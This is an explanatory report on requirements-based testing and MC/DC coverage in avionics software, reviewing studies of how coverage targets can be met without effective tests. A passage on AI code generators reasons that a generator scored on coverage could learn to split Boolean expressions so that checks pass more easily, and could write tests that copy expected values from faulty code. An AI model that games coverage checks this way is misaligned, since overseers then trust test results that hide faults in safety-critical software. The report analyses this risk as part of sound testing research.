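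Testers must base all tests on the requirements, both for normal operation and for abnormal inputs. They check that the tests cover every requirement, run them, and then examine structural coverage. According to Chilenski and Kurtz, the requirements check will generally reveal the missing functions that structural coverage overlooks. LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, describes the usual way to measure structural coverage. A tool adds function calls to a copy of the source code that record what the tests execute.

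Only tests based on requirements count toward the coverage figure. DO-178C makes this explicit, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to how it differs from the previous version. The revision also rewords a note that some readers took to mean that the number of tests depends on the coverage criterion. The guide treats this as a serious misreading because it could lead people to base tests on the code's structure.

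When the tests leave code unexecuted, the developers have to find out why. NASA's *SWE-189*, an entry in the space agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible reasons. Rapita Systems, another tool company, gives the same list with the action to take. If no test ran the delivery function's opening check for empty orders, for example, the possibilities would be these:

| Reason for the gap | What it would mean here | What to do |
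|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement says empty orders are free, but nobody tested it | Add a test for that requirement |
| Missing requirement | The shop needs the check, but no requirement mentions empty orders | Write the requirement, then test it |
| Dead code | No requirement calls for the check and the shop doesn't need it | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | Only another version of the shop uses the check | Justify it and show that it cannot run by accident |

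Dead code is left in a program by mistake, while deactivated code is there on purpose, perhaps because one program serves several aircraft models. Under DO-178C, developers must identify deactivated code when they plan the project, trace it to requirements and design a mechanism that keeps it from running. If no configuration will ever run it, they may develop it to a lower level or verify it less strictly. NASA's handbook is more lenient about dead code. It accepts that a project may leave the code in place untested, and suggests making sure it can't run by accident.

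Level A software needs a further check because compilers can add instructions that don't correspond to anything in the source code, and tests that cover all of the source may not execute all of these instructions. Developers may measure coverage on the source or the compiled code, but either way, at Level A they must look for added instructions and verify that they are correct. LDRA does this by running each test three times: once on the normal program, once with recording added to the source, and once with recording added to the compiled code.

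### What a bare target leaves out

A company that copies only the 100% coverage target from this procedure drops the parts that stop people from writing tests to fit the code. Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" in the delivery function's membership rule, and a tester needs a case in which a non-member places a large order. A tester who works from the requirement expects a fee of 5, and the test fails because the function returns 0. A tester who works from the code records 0 as the right answer, so the test passes. Both tests have the same inputs and coverage, but the one written from the code will fail when someone fixes the membership rule.

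Chilenski therefore recommended a process with no step for writing tests directly from uncovered code, "even though that will be the first temptation". If coverage falls short, he advised testers to improve how they derive tests from requirements. That teaches them more about how the system is supposed to behave, whereas a test taken from the code only shows how it does behave. The most common cause of coverage gaps he had noticed was an undocumented design or coding decision. Most of these decisions should have become requirements, and then they would have had tests.

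Requirements-based tests also need a structural coverage check. Chilenski's example is a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. One version first checks whether the three lengths can form a triangle, then determines the type. The other determines the type first, with a separate validity check for each of the three types. A tester thinking of the first design might try a single invalid input, which would leave two of the second version's three checks untested. Both versions have the same requirements, so the tester can learn only from the code that the second needs more tests.

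A coverage report doesn't show where a test came from, so reviewers have to trace each test back to a requirement. A team under pressure could still write its tests from the code and attach requirement numbers afterwards. Independent verification makes this harder, but the protection depends on how carefully people review the tests.

### Complaints about MC/DC and the HETE-2 satellite

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75% of respondents said the MC/DC requirement was difficult to meet, and 74% said its cost was substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many developers also claimed that MC/DC was marginal at best for finding errors.

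*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) observed that nobody backed up these complaints with data, since companies were unwilling to publish details of their testing. Their own trial used HETE-2, a small science satellite that MIT was building for NASA. Its attitude control software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept the satellite pointed in the right direction, and a failure could have lost the mission. Dupuy and Leveson first tested the software against its specification in a simulator, then measured MC/DC and added tests for whatever was still uncovered.

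The functional tests found many errors. One threshold was a thousand times too large because someone had left out the exponent. The software skipped a required delay before leaving one of its ten operating modes if a particular parameter triggered the switch. A negative value for the time spent in a mode, which should never occur, made the software move to the next mode too early. The tests also found missing conditions, missing default cases and a missing absolute value.

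The code that these tests had left uncovered mostly handled errors. In the simulations, no magnetometer had failed, no sensor data had been corrupted and the clock had never jumped backwards. Most of the added tests showed that this code worked, but the coverage work as a whole turned up several problems:

| Problem | How Dupuy and Leveson found it |
|---|---|
| The software used the wrong inertia matrix once the solar panels were open | They could not make a condition change value |
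| A switch between two modes could never happen, and the specification did not mention it | No test took the branch |
| A function for limiting the magnetic coils was never called and not needed | No test ran it, and the team removed it |
| The program crashed while handling an incorrect magnetometer value | An added test |
| A permanent fault in one sun sensor made the software discard the data from all of them | An added test |

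Asking why some code had not run revealed the first three errors. The inertia error started with a change to how the software recorded the state of the solar panels. A single bit originally meant "open", but the newer code used four bits, one per panel, so that 15 meant all open. Some code still checked for 1. The two inertia matrices were similar enough that the simulated satellite behaved almost normally, so the functional tests missed the error.

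A generator with a coverage target could have covered this branch without revealing the error, simply by setting the variable to 1 in a test and recording whatever the software did. Dupuy and Leveson found the error because they tried to reach the branch through the satellite's actual behavior, which proved impossible.

Measuring structural coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. MC/DC added little to the time decision coverage alone would have taken, because only 11% of the decisions combined several conditions, and the two criteria are the same for a decision with one condition. The programmers had mostly used nested "if" statements instead of Boolean operators. Dupuy and Leveson warn that this style makes MC/DC easier to reach but the logic more prone to error. Gay and colleagues later ran experiments on the effect of such differences in program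 structure.

The case for MC/DC over decision coverage is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Dupuy and Leveson report finding one problem only because MC/DC required them to check the second condition of an expression, and they acknowledge that it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would also have exposed the more serious solar panel error. They attribute this to luck, because it depended on that expression containing "or" where the other expression had "and". HETE-2 is therefore good evidence for investigating uncovered code, but much weaker evidence on which coverage criterion to use.

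The trial also covered only one program, and its final suite was larger than the original functional suite. Dupuy and Leveson did not use the same time to write more functional tests, such as simulations of failed sensors, which might have found the magnetometer crash too. But nobody working from the specification would have thought to test the checks on the clock and the bus voltage, because the specification did not include them.

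The industry's complaints and the HETE-2 result may both be right. Measuring MC/DC can only reveal what earlier tests missed, so a company that already tests its error handling thoroughly will pay for the measurement and find little. HETE-2's functional tests had left most of the error handling untested. Chilenski argues that the main purpose of structural coverage is to check whether the requirements-based testing was adequate, not to find errors. On that view, finding nothing is an acceptable result, although it's hard to say how much a company should pay for it.

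### Which logical errors escape

MC/DC adds a stricter test of Boolean logic to decision coverage, and researchers have studied that addition separately. Hayhurst and Veerhusen examined three kinds of coding error, assuming that the tests achieve MC/DC on the logic in the requirement. Such tests usually catch a wrong operator, such as "or" instead of "and".

MC/DC tests are slightly less reliable at catching a wrong variable. Suppose the requirement is "A and B" but the code checks "A and C". Eight sets of three tests satisfy MC/DC for the requirement, differing only in the values of C. Six of them produce a wrong output. Another produces only correct outputs but doesn't reach full coverage of the faulty code, so the coverage analysis reveals the error. The remaining set misses the error because B and C have the same value in every test.

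MC/DC tests can miss misplaced parentheses even when the variables all differ. The first four rows of the table below form a test set that achieves full MC/DC on both the correct expression and the faulty one.

| A | B | C | Correct: A and (B or C) | Faulty: (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true |
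| false | true | false | false | false |
| false | false | true | false | **true** |

Only a test like the one in the last row reveals the error, and MC/DC doesn't require it.

Chilenski compared the unique-cause and masking forms of MC/DC, along with a hybrid of the two, by how likely each is to detect an error. An error here means that the program computes the wrong Boolean function. A short calculation shows why the forms differ so little. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible Boolean functions of n conditions. If M different tests all give the right answer, the program could still be computing any of 2^(2ⁿ−M) functions, only one of which is correct. The chance that a wrong function picked at random passes all M tests is therefore about

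1 ÷ 2^M.

For four conditions, the minimum of five tests for unique-cause MC/DC would detect about 97% of wrong functions, and the minimum of four for masking MC/DC would detect about 94%. Chilenski found a smaller difference than the theory predicted on expressions from five airborne systems, and the three forms of MC/DC performed almost identically in a separate experiment with planted faults. He recommended the masking form because more sets of tests satisfy it, which makes it easier to apply. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* confirms that the current standard permits it.

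This calculation doesn't support MC/DC in particular, because M is the only property of the tests it uses. Any five different tests would do as well as five chosen for MC/DC. To show that the choice of tests matters, an experiment has to use realistic errors and hold the number of tests fixed.

Chilenski and Kurtz did this for the FAA when some companies proposed measuring branch coverage on compiled code in place of MC/DC. The idea seems reasonable because a compiler that uses short-circuit evaluation turns each condition into a branch of its own. For decisions with one or two conditions, the two measures are indeed equivalent. But for "(A or B) and C", three tests can take every branch without showing that B matters:

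| A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | not evaluated | false |
| false | true | false | false |
| true | not evaluated | true | true |

B changes between the first two tests, but the result stays false because C is false when B is true.

Chilenski and Kurtz planted faults in expressions with three conditions by swapping operators, negating terms and shifting parentheses. For each expression, they generated every set of four different tests that satisfied either MC/DC or branch coverage. The MC/DC sets detected all the faults, and the branch coverage sets detected 96%. With four conditions, branch coverage detected 93%.

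MC/DC's 100% detection score looks too high. Chilenski and Kurtz counted a fault as detected if the outputs were wrong or if the tests no longer reached full coverage on the faulty expression. Even under that broad definition, the four tests in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's parenthesis example meet the experiment's conditions but miss a type of fault it included. MC/DC's advantage over branch coverage is still plausible, since it requires more of the same four tests.

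MC/DC did much worse in an automotive study, *Error Detection Rate of MC/DC for a Case Study* (2010). Kandl and Kirner used a model checker, a tool that systematically searches a program's possible behaviors, to generate tests with the highest MC/DC the program allowed, and then planted three kinds of fault. The tests detected every wrong value but missed 8% of the wrong operators and 22% of the wrong variable names.

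These miss rates are far above the few percent that random wrong functions would suggest. A programmer's slip usually leaves most of an expression intact, so the faulty version agrees with the correct one on many more inputs than a random function would. Wrong variable names are especially hard to detect. MC/DC for "A and B" doesn't constrain C, so a generator that aims only for coverage may give C the same value as B in every test, and the tests then can't reveal that one was used in place of the other. The study used one program with planted faults, some of which may have been impossible for any test to detect. Its results are also weak evidence about aviation's full procedure, because the tests were generated by a tool to achieve coverage.

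Few of these studies help decide whether MC/DC is better than another way of choosing the same number of tests. The FAA experiment used equal numbers of tests but compared MC/DC only with a closely related form of coverage. Dupuy and Leveson added tests to an existing suite, and Kandl and Kirner measured how many faults one MC/DC suite missed. Later experiments on avionics software, covered in another section, compare generated suites with random suites of equal size.

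### Code written by AI

A search found no 2025 or 2026 statement by the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on how these rules apply to code written by AI. But the rules don't depend on a person having typed the code. The model of software development that Chilenski and Kurtz derived from DO-178B already allowed for code from "either manual or automated means".

The regulatory work on AI found for this report concerns other uses. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI in aviation, EASA expects the near-term uses to be systems that support operations or human decisions, and tools that find patterns in safety data. It cautions that requirements may not fully describe the behavior of a system that learns from data. This is less of a problem for source code written by a language model, because testers can check it against requirements like any other code.

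A standard for aircraft systems with AI, ED-324 or ARP6983, was also still in preparation in mid-2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives its planned publication date as the end of 2026. The slides also mention ISO 22440, a draft international standard on AI and functional safety that has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

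Unless regulators decide otherwise, a Level A function written by a language model would presumably need the same requirements, tests and MC/DC as any other. Independence would probably be the hardest part to preserve. A developer could have one instance of a model write the code and another write the tests, but both might misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. The tests would then pass with full coverage and trace back to the misread requirement. DO-178C predates such tools and doesn't settle whether two instances of one model count as independent.

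## Rewriting a program so that MC/DC is easier to reach

Two programs can behave identically and still need different tests for full MC/DC, because the criterion applies to each decision as the programmer wrote it. Someone who finds MC/DC hard to reach can therefore rewrite the program instead of improving the tests.

### The same logic in one expression or two

Gay and colleagues illustrate this with a function of three inputs. One version is a single expression:

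```
out_1 = (in_1 or in_2) and in_3
```

The other stores half of the logic in an intermediate variable:

```
expr_1 = in_1 or in_2
out_1 = expr_1 and in_3
```

They give two sets of four tests. Set 2 achieves full MC/DC on both versions, but Set 1 achieves it only on the split version. In Set 1, whenever exactly one of `in_1` and `in_2` is true, `in_3` is false and masks it. Those tests still count in the split version because `in_1` only has to change `expr_1`, whereas in the single expression it has to change the output. Set 1 shows only `in_3` changing the output, which is one condition out of three, so its MC/DC falls to 33% on the single expression.

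Now suppose the programmer typed "or" where the requirement calls for "and".

| in_1 | in_2 | in_3 | Set 1 | Set 2 | Output as written ("or") | Right output ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | yes | yes | false | false |
| false | false | true | yes | yes | false | false |
| false | true | false | yes | | false | false |
| true | true | true | yes | | true | true |
| true | false | true | | yes | true | **false** |
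| false | true | true | | yes | true | **false** |

Every test in Set 1 passes, but two tests in Set 2 fail and reveal the error. Any set with full MC/DC on the single expression must include the fifth row, so it would reveal the error.

Set 1 is an unlucky choice, though. Of the 70 ways to pick four of the eight possible inputs, twelve achieve full masking MC/DC on the split version, and only three do so on the single expression. Set 1 is the only one of the twelve that misses the wrong operator. But in each of the nine sets that satisfy only the split version, at least one of `in_1` and `in_2` is not shown to affect the output. If the requirement were just "in_2 and in_3", the program would be wrong to use `in_1` at all, and five of the twelve sets would miss that mistake.

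Nested "if" statements, which the HETE-2 programmers favored, can have the same effect. If the program checks `in_3` first, it evaluates "in_1 or in_2" only when `in_3` is true, so masked tests never reach that decision. If it checks "in_1 or in_2" first, Set 1 has full coverage again.

Aviation authorities noticed a cruder version of the problem years earlier. In 2002 the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of software specialists from the American, European and Canadian authorities, wrote *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a position paper without official force. It responded to companies that counted only the decisions at branch points. Under that definition, a programmer could move all the Boolean logic into assignments and leave a bare `if E`, which two tests cover. CAST recommended keeping aviation's broader definition,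 which includes assignments, and considered this enough to deal with logic spread over several statements.

Gay and colleagues' example shows that CAST's rule isn't enough. CAST's own illustration, in which A is "B or C" and E is "A and D", has the same logic. Under CAST's rule, tests must show that B affects A and that A affects E, but not that B affects E. Ordinary branch coverage doesn't even require tests to show that B affects A, so it still has the weakness that CAST wanted to remove.

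### Results on four avionics systems

Gay and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on four systems from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins. Two manage cockpit displays, and two choose the operating modes of a flight guidance system. A tool produced two equivalent versions of each system. The simple form had a separate variable for almost every operation, while the complex form replaced most of those variables with the expressions that defined them. The largest system had 576 expressions in its simple form and 28 in its complex form.

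The researchers generated the tests with a model checker. For each combination that MC/DC requires, they asserted that the program could never produce it and used the model checker's counterexample as a test. They then discarded redundant tests in random order, without lowering coverage, to produce 100 suites for each version. They also made between 912 and 8,145 mutants of each version, excluding those that no test could detect.

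| System | Tests needed, simple form | Tests needed, complex form | MC/DC of simple-form tests on the complex form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display 1 | 27 | 450 | 13% |
| Display 2 | 69 | 250 | 53% |
| Vertical guidance | 68 | 334 | 32% |
| Lateral guidance | 28 | 63 | 68% |

The complex form needed 125% to 1,567% more tests than the simple form. Tests built on the complex form reached at least 99% of achievable MC/DC on the simple form. The coverage figures are shares of what is achievable because no test can produce some of the combinations.

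Some of the same researchers had found a similar drop in coverage in an earlier study, *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* (Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2008). They ran tests made for the simple forms of six avionics systems on the complex forms and reached between 14% and 88% of achievable coverage. Two toy programs lost almost no coverage because they contained few complicated decisions.

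The clearest comparison of fault detection in the 2016 study runs all the tests on the simple form, so that the program and the mutants are the same. These are the median shares of mutants detected when the tests check only the program's outputs:

| System | Simple-form tests | Same number of complex-form tests | Full set of complex-form tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display 1 | 1.5% | 25.0% | 75.5% |
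| Display 2 | 85.0% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| Vertical guidance | 51.2% | 74.4% | 90.2% |
| Lateral guidance | 61.0% | 72.2% | 82.6% |

Gay and colleagues report the gain for Display 1 as 5,068%. That figure is correct, but it is so large mainly because a gain of 74 percentage points is divided by a starting point of only 1.46%. Display 2 gained 5.5 points from a base of 85%, an increase of only 6%, and even perfect detection would have been an increase of 18%. The low starting point also explains a second figure in the paper, 4,542%, which comes from comparing each suite on the form it was built for, where detection in Display 1 rose from 1.46% to 67.78%. Percentage points give a better idea of what a developer would lose.

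The middle column separates the benefit of better tests from the benefit of more tests. When the suites were the same size, more than half of the improvement remained in three systems, but only about a third remained in Display 1. In that system, 27 complex-form tests reached 97% of achievable MC/DC on the complex form but detected only a quarter of the mutants. Covering the last 3% took another 423 tests and tripled detection, so a target of 95% would have lost most of the benefit there.

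The simple-form tests for Display 1 triggered many faults, but the wrong values often didn't reach an output. When Gay and colleagues compared every internal variable with its correct value, the same tests detected 72% of the mutants. That comparison requires specifying correct values for 576 variables, which the researchers consider impractical. When they compared only the 28 variables that both forms share, the tests detected 5% of the mutants.

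These results are probably close to a worst case. The model checker leaves inputs at default values such as "false" where it can and stops as soon as it has met a coverage obligation, which favors tests like those in Set 1. Gay and colleagues say that, in their experience, such tests are less effective than those from other methods. Under DO-178C, the requirements-based tests would be the same for both forms of the program. The harm from splitting the expressions would then come later, when the coverage analysis reported fewer gaps to investigate.

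Some of those hidden gaps may come from useless code. In one flight guidance system that Rajan and colleagues studied, tests could achieve 91% MC/DC on the simple form but only 42% on the complex form. Many conditions could change an intermediate variable but never the program's behavior. In the simple form, most of this code looks necessary.

### Why developers split expressions

Splitting expressions makes MC/DC easier to satisfy, since the simple form needed fewer than half as many tests in every system. Gay and colleagues conclude that developers have an economic incentive to "cheat" the criterion, and note that tools like their own would automate this. They don't present evidence that any company has done so.

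Developers also have innocent reasons to write the simple form. A well-named intermediate variable makes code easier to read, and storing a result avoids calculating it twice. Many avionics developers draw their software as diagrams in Simulink, a modeling tool, with a separate block for each "and" or "or". Gay and colleagues found that coverage tools for such models treated every block as its own decision, so an engineer could get the weakest form of MC/DC without rewriting anything.

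Compilers and measuring tools also affect the result. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) explains that optimization can erase the structure of a decision from the compiled program, and proposes protected observation points that keep each condition visible. According to Kvalsvik, GCC 14 works from the control-flow graph, a map of the routes execution can take, while Clang works from the syntax tree, which stays closer to the source code. An MC/DC figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form of the program the tool measured.

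### Measuring coverage on the complex form

Gay and colleagues recommend that organizations choose a standard, at least moderately complex form of the code for measuring coverage. Developers could still write short, readable statements, and a tool would combine them before measuring. Rajan and colleagues had also suggested a criterion that accounts for masking however the code is written. Whalen, Gay and colleagues later attempted this with observable MC/DC, in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*.

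A standard form removes the incentive to split expressions, because the tool would put them back together. It also requires larger test suites, which in these four systems had between two and 17 times as many tests. It works only if the program's author can't adjust the tool or choose which files it processes, because either would let the author decide how hard MC/DC is to reach.

Even an author without that control could exploit what the tool is unable to combine. Gay and colleagues give an example in which an "if" statement sets the intermediate variable:

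```
if in_1 or in_2:
    no_alarm = true
else:
    no_alarm = false
return in_3 and no_alarm
```

Their tool left variables like `no_alarm` alone, because languages such as C don't allow an "if" statement inside an expression. Set 1 achieves full MC/DC on this code and misses the same wrong operator as before. Values that a program saves for its next cycle cause similar trouble, since a test may end before a wrong value has any effect. CAST worried about a further hiding place, a data package that reviewers might exempt from coverage altogether. (A later section discusses programs that replace logic with lookup tables.)

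### A generator that controls the form

A code generator scored on MC/DC could learn to write split expressions more often without any intent to deceive. Suppose it writes the two versions of Gay and colleagues' example equally often, adds four different random tests to each draft, and keeps only the drafts that achieve full MC/DC. Twelve of the 70 possible test sets achieve it on the split version and three on the single expression, so 80% of the drafts it keeps will be split. If it then learns to write the two versions in that proportion and repeats the process, the share rises to 94%. The share rises because the split version passes more often, and nothing in the process represents masking or cheating.

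This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. The programs in the 2008 and 2016 studies came from avionics models, not from AI, so those studies don't measure how often a generator would split expressions or how much fault detection would suffer. Researchers could test this by training one generator with a coverage score and another without, then comparing how each distributes Boolean logic.

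The effect could be small. A capable model doesn't choose tests at random, and if it can easily find tests like Set 2, both versions will pass and selection won't favor either one. I expect more pressure toward the simple form when decisions have many conditions, or when the generator can use only a limited number of tests. The human habit of naming intermediate results could push in the same direction, because a generator trained on human code may start out writing mostly the split form.

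CAST called for reviews to check that the programmer, "either human or machine", was not intentionally or consistently moving Boolean logic to places where it needed less testing. The advice concerned companies that wanted to substitute branch coverage for decision coverage, but it is useful here too. Looking for bad intent would not catch a generator that does this, but a reviewer can look for a consistent pattern across many programs without knowing its cause. The reviewer has little chance of recognizing the pattern in a single function, where a split expression may just be good style.

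## Tests generated to reach a coverage target

A generator that cannot change a program can still raise the program's coverage by writing tests. Tools that do this existed long before AI coding agents. They turn the coverage criterion into a list of goals, one for each uncovered element, such as taking a particular branch or making a condition change the outcome of its decision. They then search for an input that meets each goal.

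Some test generators turn a model checker's counterexamples into tests, as in the avionics experiments on split expressions. Others, such as EvoSuite for Java classes, search by trial and error. *Measuring Software Testability via Automatically Generated Test Cases* (2023) describes how EvoSuite starts with random tests and changes them at random over many rounds, looking for the set that does best on the chosen coverage criteria.

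Either kind of search can stop as soon as an input meets the goal, whatever the program does afterwards. *Assessing Testing Evidence* (Heimdahl, 2015) shows a model checker's test next to a random one for a program with five inputs. The model checker's test lasted two steps, and nine of its ten values were "false" or 0. The random test lasted four steps, and none of its numbers was 0.

Tests with simple inputs can still detect faults. For the delivery function, a tool that chose the smallest possible values could reach full branch coverage with three tests: an empty order, a member's order of exactly 50, and a non-member's express order of 1. With exact assertions, these tests detect four of the five mutants, while the four handwritten tests detected three. The function returns the fee almost immediately after computing it, so later code is unlikely to hide a wrong value.

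Errors are easier to lose in software that runs in a loop and remembers values. Suppose a controller executes two lines in every cycle, and its only output is a warning lamp:

```
lamp = enabled and alarm
alarm = too_hot or too_fast
```

All values start as false. The first line uses the `alarm` value from the previous cycle, so the lamp comes on one cycle after the problem. Suppose the programmer typed `too_slow`, a different sensor, instead of `too_fast`. To cover that condition, a tool needs one cycle in which `too_slow` is the only sensor that is true. The shortest such test ends before `alarm` can affect the lamp, and a second cycle would not help if `enabled` kept its default value of false. MC/DC on the first line does require a test that lights the lamp, but the tool can use `too_hot` to light it. The finished suite has full MC/DC, and the lamp is right in every test.

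A single test of ten cycles with random inputs would reveal the mistake about 70% of the time. For each pair of neighboring cycles, there is a 1 in 8 chance that `alarm` is wrong in the first and `enabled` is true in the second. Ten cycles contain nine such pairs, which gives 1 − (7/8)⁹ ≈ 0.70.

### Targeted and random tests on seven systems

In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues measured how much this matters in realistic software. They used the four Rockwell Collins avionics systems, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two parts of a drug infusion pump. They created 250 mutants of each system.

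A model checker generated tests for four criteria: decision coverage, condition coverage (every condition takes both values), MC/DC, and observable MC/DC, a stricter version of MC/DC. The researchers then removed redundant tests in random order to make 50 suites per criterion. They compared each suite with one of equal size drawn from a pool of 1,000 random tests, each two to ten steps long. They measured size in total steps because the random tests were longer on average, so matching suites by number of tests would have given the random suites an advantage.

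They also used two oracles. The output-only oracle checks the program's outputs, as most testers do, while the maximum oracle also checks every internal variable. Both compare the program's values with correct expected values, so the experiment leaves out the problem of working out what those expected values should be.

These are the median shares of mutants detected by the output-only oracle:

| System | Tests aimed at MC/DC | Random tests, same size | Random tests filtered by MC/DC |
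|---|---|---|---|
| Display 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| Display 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| Vertical guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% |
| Lateral guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Infusion manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Infusion alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% |

On the four avionics systems, tests aimed at MC/DC detected 7% to 48% fewer mutants than random tests of the same size, and tests aimed at decision coverage detected 24% to 59% fewer. The paper's introduction gives the largest difference as 40.6%, but its detailed results include 59.2% for Display 1, where decision coverage tests detected 13% of the mutants and random tests detected 32%.

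The maximum oracle removed most of the gap. With it, targeted tests were never more than 14.6% worse and sometimes did better. In Display 1, the MC/DC tests produced a wrong internal value for 89% of the mutants but a wrong output for only 19%, so they were reaching the faults, but most of the wrong values did not affect the output.

Part of this loss probably comes from how the programs were written. For each system, the share of observable MC/DC that the tests could achieve matches what Whalen and colleagues report for the simple form of the same program. Gay and colleagues had found MC/DC to be weakest on programs in that form. MC/DC might therefore compare less poorly with random tests on programs with longer expressions.

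The docking and infusion systems gave the opposite result, with targeted tests detecting about three to twelve times as many mutants as random ones. Much of the code in these systems runs only after a specific sequence of events, which random inputs rarely produce. In the docking system, the random tests reached 49% of MC/DC and the targeted tests 92%. But the targeted tests still missed more than half of the mutants in all three systems. Some of the missed mutants may have been impossible to detect, but checking for this was impractical.

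### Real faults in the infusion pump

The infusion pump had ten real faults, seven in the manager and three in the alarms. One allowed an infusion to begin with an empty drug reservoir. Another let a patient request a further dose immediately after a restart, because the pump skipped the usual lockout. The researchers generated tests from the faulty versions, as a team would if it didn't yet know about the faults.

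On the infusion manager, a median of 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed under the output-only oracle, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. Gay and colleagues describe this as 93.4% worse fault detection, but they compared shares of failing tests because they could not tell which fault had caused each failure. A single fault can cause many failures, so these shares don't show how many faults each suite detected. The typical MC/DC suite still contained a failing test, which is enough to alert a developer that something is wrong.

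With the maximum oracle, the order reversed, and 46.0% of the MC/DC tests failed compared with 34.4% of the random ones. The MC/DC tests triggered faults more often, but they ran for only one or two steps, often too few for the effect to reach an output.

In the alarm system, over 90% of the MC/DC tests and over 90% of the random tests failed. Most of the random failures came from one fault, which made the pump miss any alarm condition present in its first step, so the high failure rate gives little information about the other two faults.

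Several of the real faults were omissions, for which a coverage tool sets no goals. For example, the manager had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion.

### Coverage as a filter

The last column of the table shows a different use of coverage, which is to filter random tests. The researchers went through the 1,000 random tests in random order and kept only those that covered something new. On the avionics systems, suites filtered by MC/DC detected 1% to 7% more mutants than unfiltered random suites of the same size, although the 1% gain on Display 1 could have been due to chance. The largest gain for any criterion was 13.1%, for observable MC/DC on vertical guidance, where detection rose from 80.2% to 90.7%. Filtering did not improve detection on the docking system, because no random test had reached most of the code.

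These gains are modest. The difference between filtered and targeted suites is larger, even though their coverage was almost the same. On vertical guidance, the filtered suites had 99.4% MC/DC and detected 82% of the mutants, while the targeted suites had 100% and detected 59%, so a reviewer who saw only coverage would have slightly preferred the weaker suites. Suite size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since random suites of the same size as the filtered and targeted suites detected 77% and 78%, respectively.

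### Observable MC/DC

If effects disappear before they reach an output, an obvious remedy is to make the criterion require that they arrive. Whalen and colleagues did this with observable MC/DC. It asks whether a condition can change something the oracle checks, not just its own decision. For a program P and a condition c, let P[v/c] be the same program with c forced to the value v. A test set T must satisfy two requirements for every condition:

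P(t) ≠ P[true/c](t) for some test t in T, and
P(t) ≠ P[false/c](t) for some test t in T,

where P(t) stands for the values that the oracle checks. In the lamp example, one test would have to set the second sensor to true in the first cycle and `enabled` to true in the next. The lamp would then give the wrong answer and expose the mistake.

Running every altered program would be slow, so Whalen and colleagues attach a tag to each condition and follow it through the calculation. In "x and y", for example, a tag on x passes through only if y is true. The method slightly overcounts the conditions that affect the output. If both branches of an "if" set the output to 0, the condition's tag reaches the output even though the condition changes nothing.

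In the Risks study, tests aimed at observable MC/DC detected more mutants than random tests of equal size on all seven systems:

| System | Observable MC/DC tests | Random tests, same size | Observable MC/DC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display 1 | 90.5% | 83.5% | 99.9% |
| Display 2 | 95.7% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Vertical guidance | 97.5% | 77.4% | 98.2% |
| Lateral guidance | 95.3% | 90.1% | 93.4% |
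| Shuttle docking | 26.9% | 2.0% | 50.9% |
| Infusion manager | 43.3% | 12.1% | 56.1% |
| Infusion alarms | 58.3% | 15.4% | 76.2% |

Fault detection on Display 1 rose from 18.6% with ordinary MC/DC to 90.5% with observable MC/DC, but much of the gain came from having more tests, since random suites of the larger size detected 83.5%. In Whalen and colleagues' own experiment, the simple form of this system needed 236 tests for observable MC/DC and 26 for ordinary MC/DC.

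The results on real faults were mixed. Observable MC/DC tests failed more often than random ones on the infusion manager (40.4% against 30.3%), but much less often on the alarm system (40.4% against 94.4%). Gay and colleagues suggest that the generated inputs seldom raised an alarm in the first step, where the most easily triggered fault was.

The benefit extends beyond these systems. In *Ensuring the Observability of Structural Test Obligations*, Meng, Gay and Whalen added the same requirement to four coverage criteria on 45 systems, 40 of them open-source. With the output-only oracle, mutant detection rose by 126% on average, although systems with very low starting points can inflate the average. With the maximum oracle, the gain was only 12%, according to *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022). We would expect this difference if the requirement helps mainly by getting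 errors to an output.

Generating the tests took between about 2 and 25 times as long on average, though the extra time was usually seconds or minutes. A more serious problem is that many coverage goals become impossible to meet. Whalen and colleagues found that only 57.5% were achievable in one version of Display 2. A model checker can prove that the rest are impossible, but a team using another method would have to justify each unmet goal itself.

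Observable MC/DC also makes two of the tricks from earlier sections less useful. In Whalen and colleagues' experiment, splitting expressions changed its fault detection by at most 3 percentage points, compared with 14 to 79 points for ordinary MC/DC. Heimdahl defines coverage as C(P,T,O), a function of the program, the tests and the oracle. If a tool took O from the assertions in the tests, the four calls to the delivery function that have no assertions would score zero. But a generator could still copy its expected values from a faulty program, because the criterion requires an effect to reach a check but doesn't require the check to be correct.

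### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzers try to increase coverage, and they do find bugs. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes, uncaught errors and runs that never end. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), one of the best known, changes existing inputs at random and records which code locations run one after another. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies* explains that AFL keeps any input that produces a new pair of consecutive locations and makes further inputs from it.

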